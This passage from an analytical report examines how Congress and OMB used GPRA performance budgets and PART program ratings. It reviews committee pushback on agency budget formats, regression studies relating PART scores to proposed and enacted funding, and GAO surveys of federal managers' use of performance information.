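The House Appropriations Committee responded by telling VA "to refrain from incorporating 'performance-based' budget documents" in its 2005 justification and to keep the performance plan as a separate volume. VA still submitted a performance-based budget, as OMB's instructions required. The committee called this a "wasteful practice" and rejected the proposed accounts for the second year in a row. It described the performance budget from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) as a "strategic planning document for departmental managers" and told HUD not to include it or its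 structure in the next request. HUD complied, and the committee thanked the department for doing so.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began organizing its budget justification around strategic goals in fiscal year 1999, well before OMB required agencies to do so. Congress accepted the format but made EPA supply figures by program as well, and subcommittee staff said they generally worked from the program figures. In 2004, after seven years, the House and Senate committees urged EPA to reformat its justification. In response, EPA arranged its fiscal year 2006 request by account and program, with the strategic goals more or less a supplement.

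One committee told the Departments of Transportation and the Treasury and several independent agencies to go back to the traditional layout, and threatened to take money away if they didn't. It said it would then assume their budget offices had "excess resources that can be applied to other, more critical missions."

Part of the dispute was about control. An agency needs legal authority to move money between accounts. Within an account, it can often move money between line items, which is called reprogramming, and has to notify the committees only above a set amount. Fewer, broader lines give the agency more freedom. NASA officials told GAO that leaving out details such as the separate costs of building the space shuttle's external tanks and its main engines had in effect given managers more room to move money between them. So even a committee that cared a great deal about performance could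 have a good reason to resist a performance format.

OMB had told agencies to consult the committees before changing the format, but some committee staff said the agencies had not consulted them enough or had taken little notice of their views. In March 2004, after agencies had sent Congress their first mandatory performance budgets, Government Executive was still reporting advice that managers ask lawmakers how and where they wanted performance material presented.

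### Why Congress accepted NASA's accounts

NASA, VA and the Department of Justice all proposed new accounts for the whole agency, and Congress appropriated money under the new structure only for NASA. (It also approved new accounts for one part of the Justice Department, the Drug Enforcement Administration.)

Several features of NASA's plan probably helped. NASA grouped its money under recognizable activities, such as space science and space flight, and then by program. It linked these to its strategic goals but did not try to calculate the cost of each goal, so the committees could still see what they were paying for. NASA also moved gradually, developing the approach from 1995, proposing to drop a single account for fiscal year 2002, and introducing the full version two years later with a new financial system. Supplementary tables showed staff and administrative costs at each NASA center.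 A congressional staff member told GAO that including all the costs gave useful context for NASA's spending on facilities and civil servants.

Congress also kept its control over how NASA moved money. For fiscal year 2004, the House committee required notice of shifts above $500,000, and the Senate committee required notice of shifts above $250,000. NASA asked for a limit of $10 million and for permission to move money freely among broad themes, but Congress did not agree to either request.

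The quality of an agency's GPRA reporting doesn't seem to have had much effect on how committees responded to its budget format. In the Mercatus Center's scoring of 24 agencies' annual reports, as Ellig reports it, Transportation, Veterans Affairs and Labor came second, third and joint fifth for fiscal year 1999, and took the top three places for fiscal year 2008. Committees told all three to return to older budget formats. NASA was joint fourteenth for 1999 and twentieth for 2008. The scores measured how well a report informed the public, which is not what an appropriator needs, and neither year is the year of the dispute. Even so, nothing in them suggests that an agency could persuade a committee by writing a better report.

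### Evidence that Congress used some figures

The staff who complained about performance budgets were largely asking for performance information, since workload and the number of claims processed are outputs, and GPRA covers outputs as well as outcomes. Heinrich (2011), in *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter*, cites the scholar Beryl Radin's observation that appropriations committees objected to GPRA's focus on outcomes and its neglect of processes and outputs. State officials similarly told GAO that outcome measures and evaluations were useful in budget debates, but that legislators relied most on workload and output measures when they set funding.

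There is a sensible reason for this preference. Suppose an office expects 200,000 benefit claims and each costs $300 to process (the numbers are hypothetical). Then:

funding needed = workload × unit cost = 200,000 × $300 = $60 million

If a subcommittee provides $54 million instead, it can expect the office to process about 20,000 fewer claims. This roughly answers the question of what more or less money would buy, which GPRA's pilots had struggled with. A goal such as improving veterans' quality of life does not allow this calculation. The calculation has limits, because the next claim may cost more or less than the average one, and processing a claim quickly does not necessarily help the person who made it. But a committee that worked this way was using performance figures in its decisions, even while it ordered the agency to remove the "performance" material from its request.

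Committees also encouraged agencies to use the information themselves. The House Appropriations Committee urged the agencies funded through the Labor bill to treat outcome and performance measures as "the primary management tool for resource allocation." The Senate committee gave the Labor Department similar advice, but in the same report it required the department to submit its next budget request in the traditional structure, with any extra performance information in an appendix.

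In a few cases, performance goals influenced Congress's rules and procedures. Congress changed EPA's reprogramming rules to expressly let the agency move money within a strategic objective. This gave a GPRA goal some practical effect on spending, although Congress still set specific amounts by program. The House and Senate committees also used the FAA's restructured budget for two years, until the House committee decided it was "inferior to the previous structure."

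GAO looked for evidence that Congress used PART and published its findings in a second report, *Performance Budgeting*, in October 2005. It interviewed House and Senate committee staff from both parties who dealt with four agencies, and searched two years of hearing records and committee reports. It found several hearings and pieces of legislation related to PART, but concluded that OMB had had "limited success in engaging Congress." A hearing can discuss a rating system without using its ratings. Coburn's hearing was about why Congress neglected PART, but a count of mentions would include it as exposure to PART.

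In the interviews, staff doubted PART itself, the way OMB had defined programs, and the usefulness of the goals and measures. Most said they would be more likely to use PART in their work if OMB consulted them early about which programs to review and when, what evidence to accept, and how to present the results. GAO recommended that OMB do so, and suggested that Congress find a more structured way to say which performance goals it cared about.

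Support for performance budgeting varied across Congress. Moynihan's OMB examiner said the oversight committees were supportive but had "very little clout." A speaker at a 2003 House hearing described GPRA as a law that sought to tie agencies' funds to their annual results, which is more than it requires. At a House Budget Committee hearing on performance budgeting two years later, the opening speaker doubted that most people understood the concept or had even heard of it. The appropriators, who set the amounts, were the least enthusiastic. Committee members' incentives could explain this, but the appropriators may also have been the only ones who had to work with the documents.

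### What the documents leave out

Appropriations staff do much of their work in private. They phone agencies, ask for tables and brief members before a hearing. GAO's 2000 study *Managing for Results* found that congressional staff got information both formally and informally. They regularly wanted to know about the quality, quantity and efficiency of a program's work and its progress toward its objectives. Some of this came from formal documents, including the annual performance plans that GPRA requires, but staff needed other information as issues came up. A researcher who reads only bills, reports and transcripts will miss most of this private work.

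A low count is therefore compatible with very different amounts of use. Leaving aside mentions that involve no real use:

share of decisions with a recorded use = share with any use × share of uses that someone records

A count of 6 percent would mean that committees used PART in 6 percent of cases if they recorded every use, but in 60 percent if they recorded only one use in ten. Nobody knows the recording rate, and it could easily differ between committees.

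The counts are better evidence that performance figures seldom changed allocations than that legislators never considered them. A subcommittee that reads a poor result but leaves the funding alone because it thinks the program needs time has little reason to write this down. But if it cuts the program because of that result, it has good reason to cite the figure, which helps defend the cut against the program's supporters. If performance figures had often led to cuts, the committees' reports would probably contain more than a handful of them.

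Explicit statements by committee members and their staff are stronger evidence than silence. Subcommittee staff told GAO that they generally did not use EPA's or Labor's performance-based budgets. Teresa Curristine, quoted by Ellig, studied GPRA at the Department of Transportation and concluded from interviews with appropriators that they would not use performance measures to decide highway funding. Statements like these make it fairly clear that several subcommittees did not use the documents that OMB and the agencies had designed for them, though the same people may have used output figures from other sources.

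All of this evidence predates the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which came closer to what the staff had asked for by requiring agencies to consult congressional committees every two years. In 2020, OMB said that Congress had held no hearing focused on performance data "for years", which suggests that the new requirement had not changed much. But OMB was defending its decision to delete the guidance on GPRA at the time, and committees might also use performance figures outside hearings.

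## Statistical studies of program ratings and funding

Committees rarely mentioned performance ratings in their documents, but the ratings may still have affected funding. A subcommittee can cut a program because of a poor score and give some other reason, or none. Statistical studies can look for this effect without relying on stated reasons, by comparing each program's rating with the change in its budget to see whether programs with better ratings got more money.

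Researchers could compare PART ratings with funding because OMB gave every program a score and published it along with a proposed budget. An annual GPRA report covers a whole agency and has many targets but no overall score to compare with the agency's appropriation. All the studies below therefore concern PART scores, not GPRA reports. The earliest studies look at the President's budget requests. An effect should be easiest to find there because OMB both assigned the scores and prepared the requests.

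### GAO's estimate for fiscal 2004

In January 2004 GAO published an analysis of the 234 programs that OMB had rated for the fiscal 2004 budget. GAO excluded a few programs that were hard to classify, as well as mandatory programs, such as veterans' pensions, because Congress does not decide their funding in the annual spending bills. For the remaining 196, it compared the PART score with the percentage change in funding that the President proposed.

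It used regression, a method that finds the straight line closest to all the programs at once. (The usual version makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible.) The line was:

proposed change in funding (%) = −25.7 + 0.54 × PART score

The slope was 0.54, so each additional point on the PART score went with about half a percent more proposed funding. The predicted change was roughly zero for a program with a score of 48 and an increase of about 17 percent for one with a score of 80.

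GAO then split the programs into three groups by size. The slope was 1.07 for small programs, 0.31 for medium ones and 0.19 for large ones. The true value probably lies within about two standard errors of each estimate, where the standard error measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. By that test, only the slope for small programs was clearly above zero. The slope for large programs depended heavily on one community policing program, which the President wanted to cut by 77 percent. GAO concluded that the effect existed only for small programs.

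We would expect this if large programs have constituencies that protect them, but GAO's conclusion is a little stronger than its numbers support. The slopes for small and medium programs differ by 0.77, with a standard error of about 0.45, so the difference could be due to chance. Failing to detect an effect among 67 medium programs doesn't show that there was none.

The scores were also a poor guide to what would happen to any one program. In GAO's regressions they never explained more than about 15 percent of the variation in proposed budget changes, and in the regression above they explained 6 percent. Gilmour and Lewis report that in the following year's ratings, two programs had the same very low score of 15. The President proposed a 16 percent increase for veterans' compensation but no funding for the Justice Department's State Criminal Alien Assistance program.

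The slope, which measures how much difference a better score makes on average, can matter even when the share of explained variation is low. That share measures how well someone could guess a program's budget from its score alone. Budgets also change for many other reasons, including wars, new laws and the end of construction projects, so a rating could have a real effect and still explain little of the variation.

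Ratings can influence budgets even when studies find no average relationship between scores and funding. OMB rated the Internal Revenue Service's work on compliance with the earned income tax credit "ineffective," then proposed more money for the agency to carry out an improvement plan. It rated a program to secure nuclear materials abroad "effective" but proposed less money because delays in reaching international agreements had left the program with unspent funds. If OMB responded to low ratings by cutting one program's budget by 20 percent and giving another 20 percent more to fix its problems, the average effect would be zero even though the ratings changed both budgets.

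GAO counted 612 recommendations that OMB made for the 234 programs after these reviews. Of these, 82 percent concerned how agencies designed, managed or assessed the programs rather than funding.

### How outliers change the answer

Gilmour and Lewis, two political scientists, analyzed the same 234 ratings and budget request. Their estimates were 0.08 to 0.12 percent per point, about a fifth of GAO's.

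Most of the gap probably comes from Gilmour and Lewis's decision to drop 29 programs for which the President proposed a change of more than 50 percent. This was sensible, partly because percentages exaggerate changes to small programs. Tripling a $2 million program counts as a 200 percent increase, and a few such cases can change the slope of the fitted line. The dropped programs had a median budget of $27 million, compared with $390 million for the rest. Gilmour and Lewis also thought that ending a program involves a different process from adjusting its budget by 3 or 4 percent. They acknowledged that the slope would have been steeper with the 29 programs included.

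But if OMB used bad ratings mainly to justify ending small programs, leaving out every change above 50 percent removes those cases. Gilmour and Lewis made this point in their second study, which covered the fiscal 2005 budget. By then OMB had cited performance in support of very large changes, including proposals to eliminate programs, so the study included all changes up to 100 percent. The slope was 0.47 for the cohort of programs that OMB had first rated the year before and 0.39 for the cohort of 176 newly rated programs.

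The table shows what each estimate would mean for a $100 million program whose score was 20 points higher. At 0.11 percent per point, the difference is 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 percent, or $2.2 million. At 0.47 percent per point, it is 9.4 percent, or $9.4 million. Both differences are measured against what the program would otherwise have received, so a program with a higher score could still face a cut.

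| Study | Budget | Programs | Left out | Percent per point | 20 points on $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 2004 | 196 | Mandatory programs | 0.54 | $10.7 million |
| Gilmour and Lewis | 2004 | 176 | Changes above 50% | 0.11 | $2.2 million |
| Gilmour and Lewis, first cohort | 2005 | 204 | Changes above 100% | 0.47 | $9.4 million |
| Gilmour and Lewis, second cohort | 2005 | 164 | Changes above 100% | 0.39 | $7.8 million |

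The rise from 0.11 to 0.47 may mean that OMB learned to use its own ratings, but this is hard to judge because the cutoff also changed. Gilmour and Lewis reported that their main 2005 results changed little when they went back to the 50 percent cutoff, except that they became less precise, which suggests that the cutoff doesn't explain the whole rise. However, the estimates in the first two rows differ by even more than those for the two years, although they use the same ratings and the same budget. Any single figure for PART's effect on the President's requests therefore depends on which programs are counted.

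The pattern by program size was less consistent in 2005 than GAO's results suggest. In the first cohort, the slopes work out to 1.34 for programs under $75 million, 0.44 for medium programs and 0.06 for those above $500 million. In the second cohort, they were 0.36, 0.60 and 0.23, so medium programs had the steepest slope. Large programs had the smallest slope in both cohorts.

### Whether politics explains both the score and the budget

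A Republican White House assigned the scores and also wrote the budget requests. Officials who disliked a program might have both scored it low and proposed cutting it, so a low score could accompany a cut without causing it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because the regression leaves out a factor, here political favor, that affects both the scores and the budget requests.

For fiscal 2004, Gilmour and Lewis tried to measure political favor by department. They counted a program as "Democratic" if it belonged to Housing and Urban Development, Labor, Health and Human Services, the Environmental Protection Agency, or to Commerce, Education or Energy, which Republicans had proposed abolishing. The measure is crude, as they acknowledged. President Bush had made education a priority, for instance. Adding this measure and other controls left the slope at about 0.11.

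That did not settle the question, because politics might also have shaped the scores. In related work, the two had found that programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 5.5 points lower than those created under Republican ones. They therefore used a method called two-stage least squares.

The first stage predicts each program's score partly from facts that should affect how well a program is run but should not directly affect its budget. Gilmour and Lewis used three: whether a political appointee ran the program, whether a commission ran it, and whether its manager served a fixed term. The second stage replaces the actual score with the predicted one and compares that with the budget:

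1. predicted score = a + b × (facts about the program's management) + other controls
2. change in budget = c + β × predicted score + other controls

If an examiner marks a program down out of dislike, that lowers the actual score but should not affect the predicted one, so β should not reflect the examiner's bias.

With this method, the estimates of β ran from −0.06 to −0.09, and none was distinguishable from zero. But the standard errors had also grown, to between 0.12 and 0.17. An estimate of −0.07 with a standard error of 0.17 is consistent with effects from about −0.4 to +0.3, a range that includes the original 0.11, so the method was too imprecise to detect an effect of that size. Gilmour and Lewis said they could not tell whether politics had contaminated the scores or their own estimates were flawed.

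The method also depends on an assumption that nobody can fully check. A political appointee with good connections at the White House may win more money for a program whatever its score. The first stage would then reintroduce some of the political influence it was supposed to remove.

Gilmour and Lewis also ran the analysis separately for the two groups of departments. In the "Democratic" ones, a rating point was worth 0.18 to 0.23 percent. In the others, the estimates were negative but imprecise. OMB seemed to use the ratings selectively, applying them to programs the administration cared less about and shielding its favorites.

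The 2005 data did not support this finding. A program's department no longer made a consistent difference to its budget, and if anything the scores mattered more outside the "Democratic" departments. Gilmour and Lewis suggested that publishing the ratings might have disciplined OMB, but thought it more plausible that their measures of politics were inadequate. Because the results reversed from one year to the next, they provide little evidence about whether the administration used PART for partisan ends.

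### Following programs whose scores changed

A second year of ratings made a better test possible. A program's political origins are the same in 2005 as they were in 2004, but its score can change. If its budget moves with the change in score, those fixed origins can't be the reason. Gilmour and Lewis therefore put both the old score and the change into the regression for the first cohort:

change in budget = a + β₁ × (2004 score) + β₂ × (change in score since 2004) + other controls

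They estimated β₁ at 0.47 and β₂ at 0.44 or 0.49, depending on the controls. A point gained in the second year was worth about as much as a point held from the start. This is what one would expect if OMB looked at the current score and ignored how long a program had held it. It is probably the best evidence that ratings influenced the President's requests.

It still has weaknesses. The estimate of 0.44 has a standard error of 0.29, so it is not very firm on its own, although the 0.49 is firmer. OMB officials also told Gilmour and Lewis that they had not reassessed every program, and that most reassessments came at a program's own request. Programs presumably asked when they expected to do better. *An Analysis of the Office of Management and Budget's Program Assessment Rating*, a Mercatus Center study by Norcross and Adamson, found that only six of the 186 programs OMB had reassessed by the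 fiscal 2008 budget had dropped to a lower rating. The State Department, where senior officials took the ratings seriously from the start, did particularly well. A department that can persuade OMB to raise a score may also be good at persuading it to raise a budget, so the higher score need not have caused the larger budget.

Budget decisions could also have influenced the scores, because OMB's budget examiners helped answer the PART questions about the programs whose budgets they reviewed. An examiner who had already decided that a program should shrink could answer more strictly, in the second year as easily as in the first. To rule this out, a researcher would need scores from people with no part in the budget, or a record of what OMB intended before it scored anything.

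### Purpose mattered more than results

Results make up half of the total score, so an effect of the total is not necessarily an effect of performance. To test this, Gilmour and Lewis entered the four section scores into the regression separately, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

If OMB had followed only the total score, each section would have counted in proportion to its weight. For the first cohort, a point on the results section would have been worth half of 0.47, or about 0.24. The table compares these expected slopes with those Gilmour and Lewis found.

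| Section | Weight | First cohort, expected | First cohort, found | Second cohort, expected | Second cohort, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | 20% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Strategic planning | 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Management | 20% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Results | 50% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

In the first cohort, the results score affected funding about as much as its weight implied, but the purpose score had more than three times the effect its weight implied. In the second cohort, results had no detectable effect and purpose had a very large effect. For a $100 million program, a results score 20 points higher was associated with $4.8 million more in funding in the first cohort and $0.6 million less in the second.

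The purpose section asked whether the program addressed an existing need, and whether it duplicated what states, charities or businesses already did. A rater's politics can easily affect the answers. An official who thinks the federal government should not fund local arts projects can give such a program a low purpose score and then cut its budget, without knowing whether the projects succeed. Some of the apparent effect of ratings on funding may therefore reflect officials' policy preferences.

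Gilmour and Lewis offered a more charitable explanation, that OMB relied on purpose scores because it had too little information about results. About half of the 234 programs in the first cohort, and 41 percent of the 176 in the second, had no acceptable measures or data. If that explanation is right, purpose should have mattered most for programs without good measures. In the second cohort it did (0.75 compared with 0.57 for programs with good measures), but in the first it mattered less for those programs (0.33 compared with 0.50), and chance could explain both gaps. So the explanation is reasonable but has little support.

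GAO's regression for fiscal 2004 found a stronger link between results and funding. The coefficient per point was 0.36 for the results section and 0.33 for the purpose section, although the estimate for results was less certain. Across the studies, the total score was fairly consistently associated with the President's requests. The findings are much less consistent on whether results, as opposed to the other things OMB scored, contributed to that association.

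### What the President proposed and Congress enacted

The studies described so far examine what the President asked for. The simplest evidence on what Congress did is a set of tables that Ellig brings together, which Eileen Norcross compiled with several co-authors at the Mercatus Center. The tables show what share of the programs with each rating received more, less or the same funding.

| | President proposed | Congress enacted |
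|---|---|---|
| "Ineffective" programs cut, fiscal 2006 | 86% | 79% |
| "Ineffective" programs cut, fiscal 2007 | 75% | 30% |
| "Effective" programs increased, fiscal 2006 | 61% | 59% |
| "Effective" programs increased, fiscal 2007 | 61% | 48% |

For fiscal 2006, Congress and the President responded to the ratings in almost the same way. The next year, they differed on the programs rated "ineffective." Congress cut funding for 30 percent of these programs, increased it for another 30 percent and left the rest unchanged. It cut funding for a larger share of the "effective" programs, 38 percent, but also increased funding for a larger share of them.

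The drop from 79 to 30 percent is less dramatic than it looks, partly because OMB rated only about 3 percent of programs "ineffective." In the fiscal 2008 budget, that was some 30 programs out of 973, so a single program moves the share by about three percentage points. The two columns for 2007 also come from different papers and may not cover quite the same programs. Congress funded most agencies for fiscal 2007 through a continuing resolution, which largely carries forward the previous year's amounts. The share of programs with no change rose for every rating that year, from 5 to 14 percent among "effective" programs and from 4 to 41 percent among "ineffective" ones. Congress may have spared the weak programs less by choice than because it failed to pass its ordinary spending bills.

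Proposals to end programs altogether follow the ratings more closely. For fiscal 2008, the President proposed 91 terminations, and Norcross and Adamson could match 37 of them to a rated program. Five of these were "ineffective," six "adequate" and four "moderately effective." The other 22 had the grade "results not demonstrated." Dividing by the approximate number of programs with each rating gives these rates:

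- "ineffective": about 17 percent
- "results not demonstrated": 11 percent
- "adequate": 2 percent
- "moderately effective": 1 percent
- "effective": none

Programs rated "results not demonstrated" were far more likely to be proposed for termination than programs rated "adequate," although OMB had said that the first grade was not a verdict on a program. Having no acceptable evidence seems to have been nearly as dangerous for a program as having bad evidence. The ratings were only one of the reasons the administration gave for these proposals. Others included duplication and low federal priority.

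The President's fiscal 2006 budget proposed cutting or ending 154 programs, both rated and unrated. Norcross and Adamson report that Congress agreed to 89 of the proposals at least in part, saving $6.5 billion.

Simple tables like these cannot show why better-rated programs did better in the budget, because they do not control for a program's size, type or politics. Norcross and Adamson also raise the possibility that funding affects ratings. A program that has received steady increases for years may have the staff and data to earn a good rating, in which case its past budgets would explain both the rating and the next increase.

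### Blanchard's positive finding

Three studies used regression to test whether program ratings affected the amounts Congress appropriated. According to Heinrich's summary, Lloyd Blanchard's *PART and Performance Budgeting Effectiveness* (2008) found that programs with higher scores on the results section tended to get larger appropriations. Blanchard used ratings from the fiscal 2004 to 2007 budgets and controlled for each program's type, department and size and for a few political factors. The relationship was strongest, and statistically significant, in fiscal 2006. Blanchard concluded that Congress had "caught on" to using the results in its budget decisions.

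The timing is at least plausible. A later search of nearly 7,000 congressional hearing reports by Stalebrink and Frisco, which Heinrich also describes, found that references to PART rose from 2003 to 2006 and then declined. But Stalebrink and Frisco also concluded that members rarely applied the information when they allocated money. If Congress had been learning to use PART, its members would probably have discussed using it more.

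Fiscal 2006 was also the year when Congress's decisions were closest to the President's, so Blanchard's finding could simply reflect that agreement.

### Two studies that found no effect

Wang and Biedermann (2012), in *PART*, used the most data, covering 977 programs and the ratings from 2004 to 2008. They regressed the change in each program's appropriation on its PART score, controlling for size, type, lobbying, staff numbers, earmarks, the party associated with the program's agency, and whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress. Their estimates ranged from 0.04 to 0.08 percent per point, and they judged none statistically significant.

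This is weaker evidence of no effect than the large sample suggests. Appropriations varied enormously, and one program's grew by more than 1,000 percent. In the basic regression, the slope was 0.08 with a standard error of 0.33, so the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and +0.7. That range includes every estimate for the President's requests except those for small programs, so Wang and Biedermann could not rule out that Congress responded to the ratings as strongly as OMB did.

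The paper also reports two versions meant to cope with the uneven variation, and one of them seems to contain a mistake. It has a slope of 0.06, a standard error of 0.02 and a p-value of 0.74. (A p-value is the chance of seeing an estimate at least this far from zero if there were really no effect.) An estimate three times its standard error would normally have a p-value below 0.01 and count as clearly significant, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, and readers cannot tell which. The other version, with a slope of 0.04 and a standard error of 0.05, would make a much better case for a small or zero effect, since it leaves room for at most about 0.14 percent per point. On a $100 million program, 20 points would then be worth no more than $2.8 million.

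Wang and Biedermann also held the change in staff constant, which could hide a real effect of the ratings. A program that gets more money usually hires more people. Their analysis in effect compared programs that had hired at the same rate, and many of these would have had similar budget changes too.

Heinrich studied 95 programs in the Department of Health and Human Services in much more detail, mainly to find out how good the evidence behind the ratings was. Three researchers read the published assessments and recorded, for each question, whether the agency had supplied numbers or only descriptions, and whether the evidence came from the program itself or from outside it.

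Much of the evidence that programs gave OMB was thin. Only 9 percent of the programs offered any outside evidence when OMB asked whether they were making progress toward their long-term goals, and only 7 percent did so for their annual goals. Almost half offered nothing to show how they compared with similar programs. When OMB asked about independent evaluations, 57 percent cited outside evidence, but 46 percent gave no numbers in their answers.

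OMB appears to have taken the quality of the evidence into account. The average score on the results section was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of the five results questions that a program answered without evidence, its score was about 0.18 lower, or 0.07 lower after Heinrich controlled for program and agency characteristics. Offering only a description lowered the score by about 0.05 with or without these controls. Programs that did not measure their long-term outcomes also had lower overall scores. These patterns count against the view that examiners simply made up the ratings.

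Heinrich compared each program's funding in the year before its assessment with its funding in fiscal 2008. Neither the overall score, the results score, nor any measure of the quality of the evidence predicted the change, but the amount of attention Congress paid to the agency did. Programs also gained less in agencies that relied more on subjective or workload-based indicators, which was closer to what PART's designers wanted. But the measure of reliance on those indicators describes a whole agency, and the sample covered only 15 agencies.

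Heinrich measured funding changes in dollars, which weakens the null result on funding. The department runs Medicare and Medicaid, where spending can rise by billions in a year because, for example, more people enroll. Funding changes in the sample averaged $1.1 billion, with a standard deviation of $10.5 billion, so a few enormous programs probably dominate the estimates. In Heinrich's estimate, a 0.1 increase in the results score was associated with about $960 million less funding, with a standard error of about $660 million. With errors that large, the regression could not have detected an extra $10 million for a medium-sized program. GAO had excluded mandatory programs for a similar reason. When it tested them separately, it found no relationship, as it had expected.

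Heinrich also argued against Blanchard's suggestion that Congress got better at using the ratings, because the year in which OMB rated a program made no significant difference to its funding. But that only tests whether programs rated in some years gained more than programs rated in others. If Congress was learning, the slope relating funding to scores should have become steeper, with a good score adding more funding in later years. Testing this requires estimating the slope separately for each year or letting it vary with time.

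The thin evidence matters for judging Congress, because a committee may have been right to disregard a score based mostly on a program's description of itself. Random errors in the scores also make the slopes hard to interpret. If half of the variation in scores is noise, the estimated effect of performance on budgets will be only about half the true effect. This problem affects only the question of whether good performance brought in money. Officials saw the published score, noise included, so the regression does not understate their response to the rating itself in the same way.

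### Whether Congress simply followed the President

Appropriations could have risen with PART scores even if members of Congress never looked at the scores, because the President's requests rose with the scores and appropriations subcommittees start partly from those requests. If the $100 million program from the earlier example scored 20 points higher, the President would request $9.4 million more for it. If Congress ignored PART and granted half of whatever change the President proposed, the program would get $4.7 million more, and a researcher comparing scores with appropriations would find that appropriations rose by about 0.24 percent per point.

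To separate the two, the regression has to include the request:

enacted change = a + β × PART score + γ × requested change

Here γ is the share of the President's proposed change that Congress adopts, and β is whatever the score adds beyond that. In the example, γ is 0.5 and β is zero. If β were positive, Congress would be favoring well-rated programs more than the President had requested, which would be much stronger evidence that someone on a committee had read the ratings. Neither Wang and Biedermann nor Heinrich included the President's request in their models, so even a clear positive result from either would not have shown whether β was positive.

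Ellig thought that Congress might have gone along with proposals that the ratings had informed, and the tables for fiscal 2006 seem consistent with this. But Norcross and Adamson found that Congress and the President often disagreed about the amounts for individual programs, even those rated "effective". A committee may also dislike a program for the same reasons OMB does. A positive β would not necessarily mean that Congress used the ratings, since members may already have favored the kinds of program that tended to score well, such as research.

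If Congress mostly followed the president's budget request, a program's rating could have changed its funding even if no committee member read the assessment. Only the OMB officials who wrote the request would have had to use the rating.

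## What federal managers and auditors report

The Senate committee behind GPRA expected the law to help program managers most. Managers have many more chances than a committee to act on a performance figure, because during the year they decide where to send inspectors, which contractor to keep and which office needs another clerk. GAO has surveyed them about their use of such figures seven times since 1997.

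### Seven surveys

GAO surveys a random sample of upper-grade civil service managers at 24 major agencies. In 2020 it sampled 3,993 of about 150,000. GAO asks to what extent they use performance information, which includes descriptions as well as numbers, when allocating resources. It counts those who answer "great" or "very great" extent, the top two of five answers. The table gives the results from GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021). The 95 percent range allows for chance in who was sampled.

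| Survey | Use it to allocate resources | 95 percent range | GAO's index of use (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 59.6% | 52.7–66.6 | – |
| 2000 | 51.3% | 48.3–54.2 | – |
| 2003 | 58.5% | 53.2–63.9 | – |
| 2007 | 55.5% | 52.0–59.0 | 3.46 |
| 2013 | 57.1% | 53.0–61.2 | 3.41 |
| 2017 | 52.7% | 48.6–56.9 | 3.39 |
| 2020 | 61.4% | 57.4–65.5 | 3.64 |

The 2020 figure is clearly higher than the 2017 figure, but not clearly higher than the 1997 figure. So the surveys do not show that managers became more likely over those 23 years to use performance information when allocating resources. The percentages also exclude managers who had no such information. In 2020, 88 percent had some, so about 54 percent of all managers (0.88 × 61.4) used it this way.

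A shortage of measures doesn't explain the flat trend. *Government Performance* (Steinhardt 2008), a GAO statement to a Senate subcommittee, reported that the share of managers with outcome measures rose from 32 to 49 percent between 1997 and 2007, and the share with output measures from 38 to 54 percent. Over the same years, reported use changed significantly for only two of the eight activities that both surveys covered. The share of managers who reported using the information to reward employees rose from 53 to 61 percent, while the share using it when adopting new approaches or changing how work was done fell from 66 to 53 percent. The figures for allocating resources were 62.5 and 59 percent, slightly higher than in the table because GAO then counted only managers who answered on the five-point scale.

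The total number of managers using the information may still have grown. Suppose the share with any performance information rose from 70 to 85 percent, and 60 percent of them used it in both years. Use among all managers would then have risen from 42 to 51 percent, although the published percentage stayed the same. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

Agencies differed widely. In 2007, 39 percent of managers at the Interior Department reported using performance information to allocate resources, compared with 70 percent at NASA. Relatively few managers reported that PART had an effect, even though its scores were associated with changes in the President's budget requests. Of the managers familiar with PART, 26 percent said its results were used in management decisions, and 14 percent thought it was improving performance.

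### Whether use really rose in 2020

GAO's index averages managers' answers to 11 questions, on a scale from 1 (no extent) to 5 (very great extent). Six are about decisions in the manager's own program, such as allocating resources and correcting problems, and the other five are about what the agency's leaders and staff do. Every agency counts equally, regardless of size. GAO treats the index as a guide to change over time, not as a measure of how much agencies use performance information.

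The index drifted down for a decade and then rose by 0.25 in 2020, equivalent to a quarter of managers moving up one step on every question, such as from "moderate" to "great." The score rose significantly at 16 of the 24 agencies. The share of managers who said that management based changes to their programs on performance information rose from 25 to 42 percent, one of the largest changes.

GAO did not investigate the causes. The pandemic may be one, because GAO ran the survey between July and December 2020, when many agencies had new emergency work and unusual reasons to watch their data. The evidence is mixed on whether the agencies most involved in the response changed most, as they should have if the pandemic were the whole explanation. Managers at Health and Human Services reported increases on nine of the 11 questions, and those at the Small Business Administration, which was lending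 to struggling firms, on seven. But managers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reported seven increases, while those at the Department of Agriculture, which runs the main food aid programs, reported none. These counts are rough, since the margin of error for a single agency could reach 16.5 percentage points.

Some of the change may have started before the pandemic. The share of managers who said their agency had offered training in using performance information in the previous three years rose from 48 percent in the 2017 survey to 57 percent in 2020. Congress had passed the Evidence Act between the two surveys, and the White House had given agencies 20 data-related actions to take in 2020. Alissa Czyz of GAO suggested in Nextgov's *More Federal Agencies Report Using Performance Data for Business Decisions, Survey Shows* (2021) that attention from Congress was a likely motive. Czyz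 told Federal News Network that GAO would be "doing some more digging" into what was happening at the agencies.

The response rate also fell, from 67 percent in 2017, according to GAO's report on that survey, to 56 percent in 2020. Managers who care about data are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, so a lower response rate could make use look more common. If r is the response rate, then:

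share of all managers = r × share among those who answered + (1 − r) × share among those who did not

If managers who didn't answer the survey were 20 points less likely in both years to use the information for allocating resources than those who did, the true shares would be about 46 percent in 2017 and 53 percent in 2020, a rise of 6.5 points instead of 8.7. Under that assumption, the lower response rate explains only part of the increase. Nonresponse could explain all of it if the two groups were alike in 2017 but 20 points apart in 2020, perhaps because the managers with the least time for data in 2020 also had the least time for surveys. GAO adjusted its estimates for differences in response by agency, age and senior executive status, but could not adjust for interest in data.

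Managers were also describing their own behavior, and GAO did not check their answers. Most managers know they are expected to say they use evidence. If they exaggerated by the same amount each time, all the scores would be too high, but the rise would still be real. Exaggeration could explain the rise only if it grew over time, which is possible after several years of official encouragement to use data.

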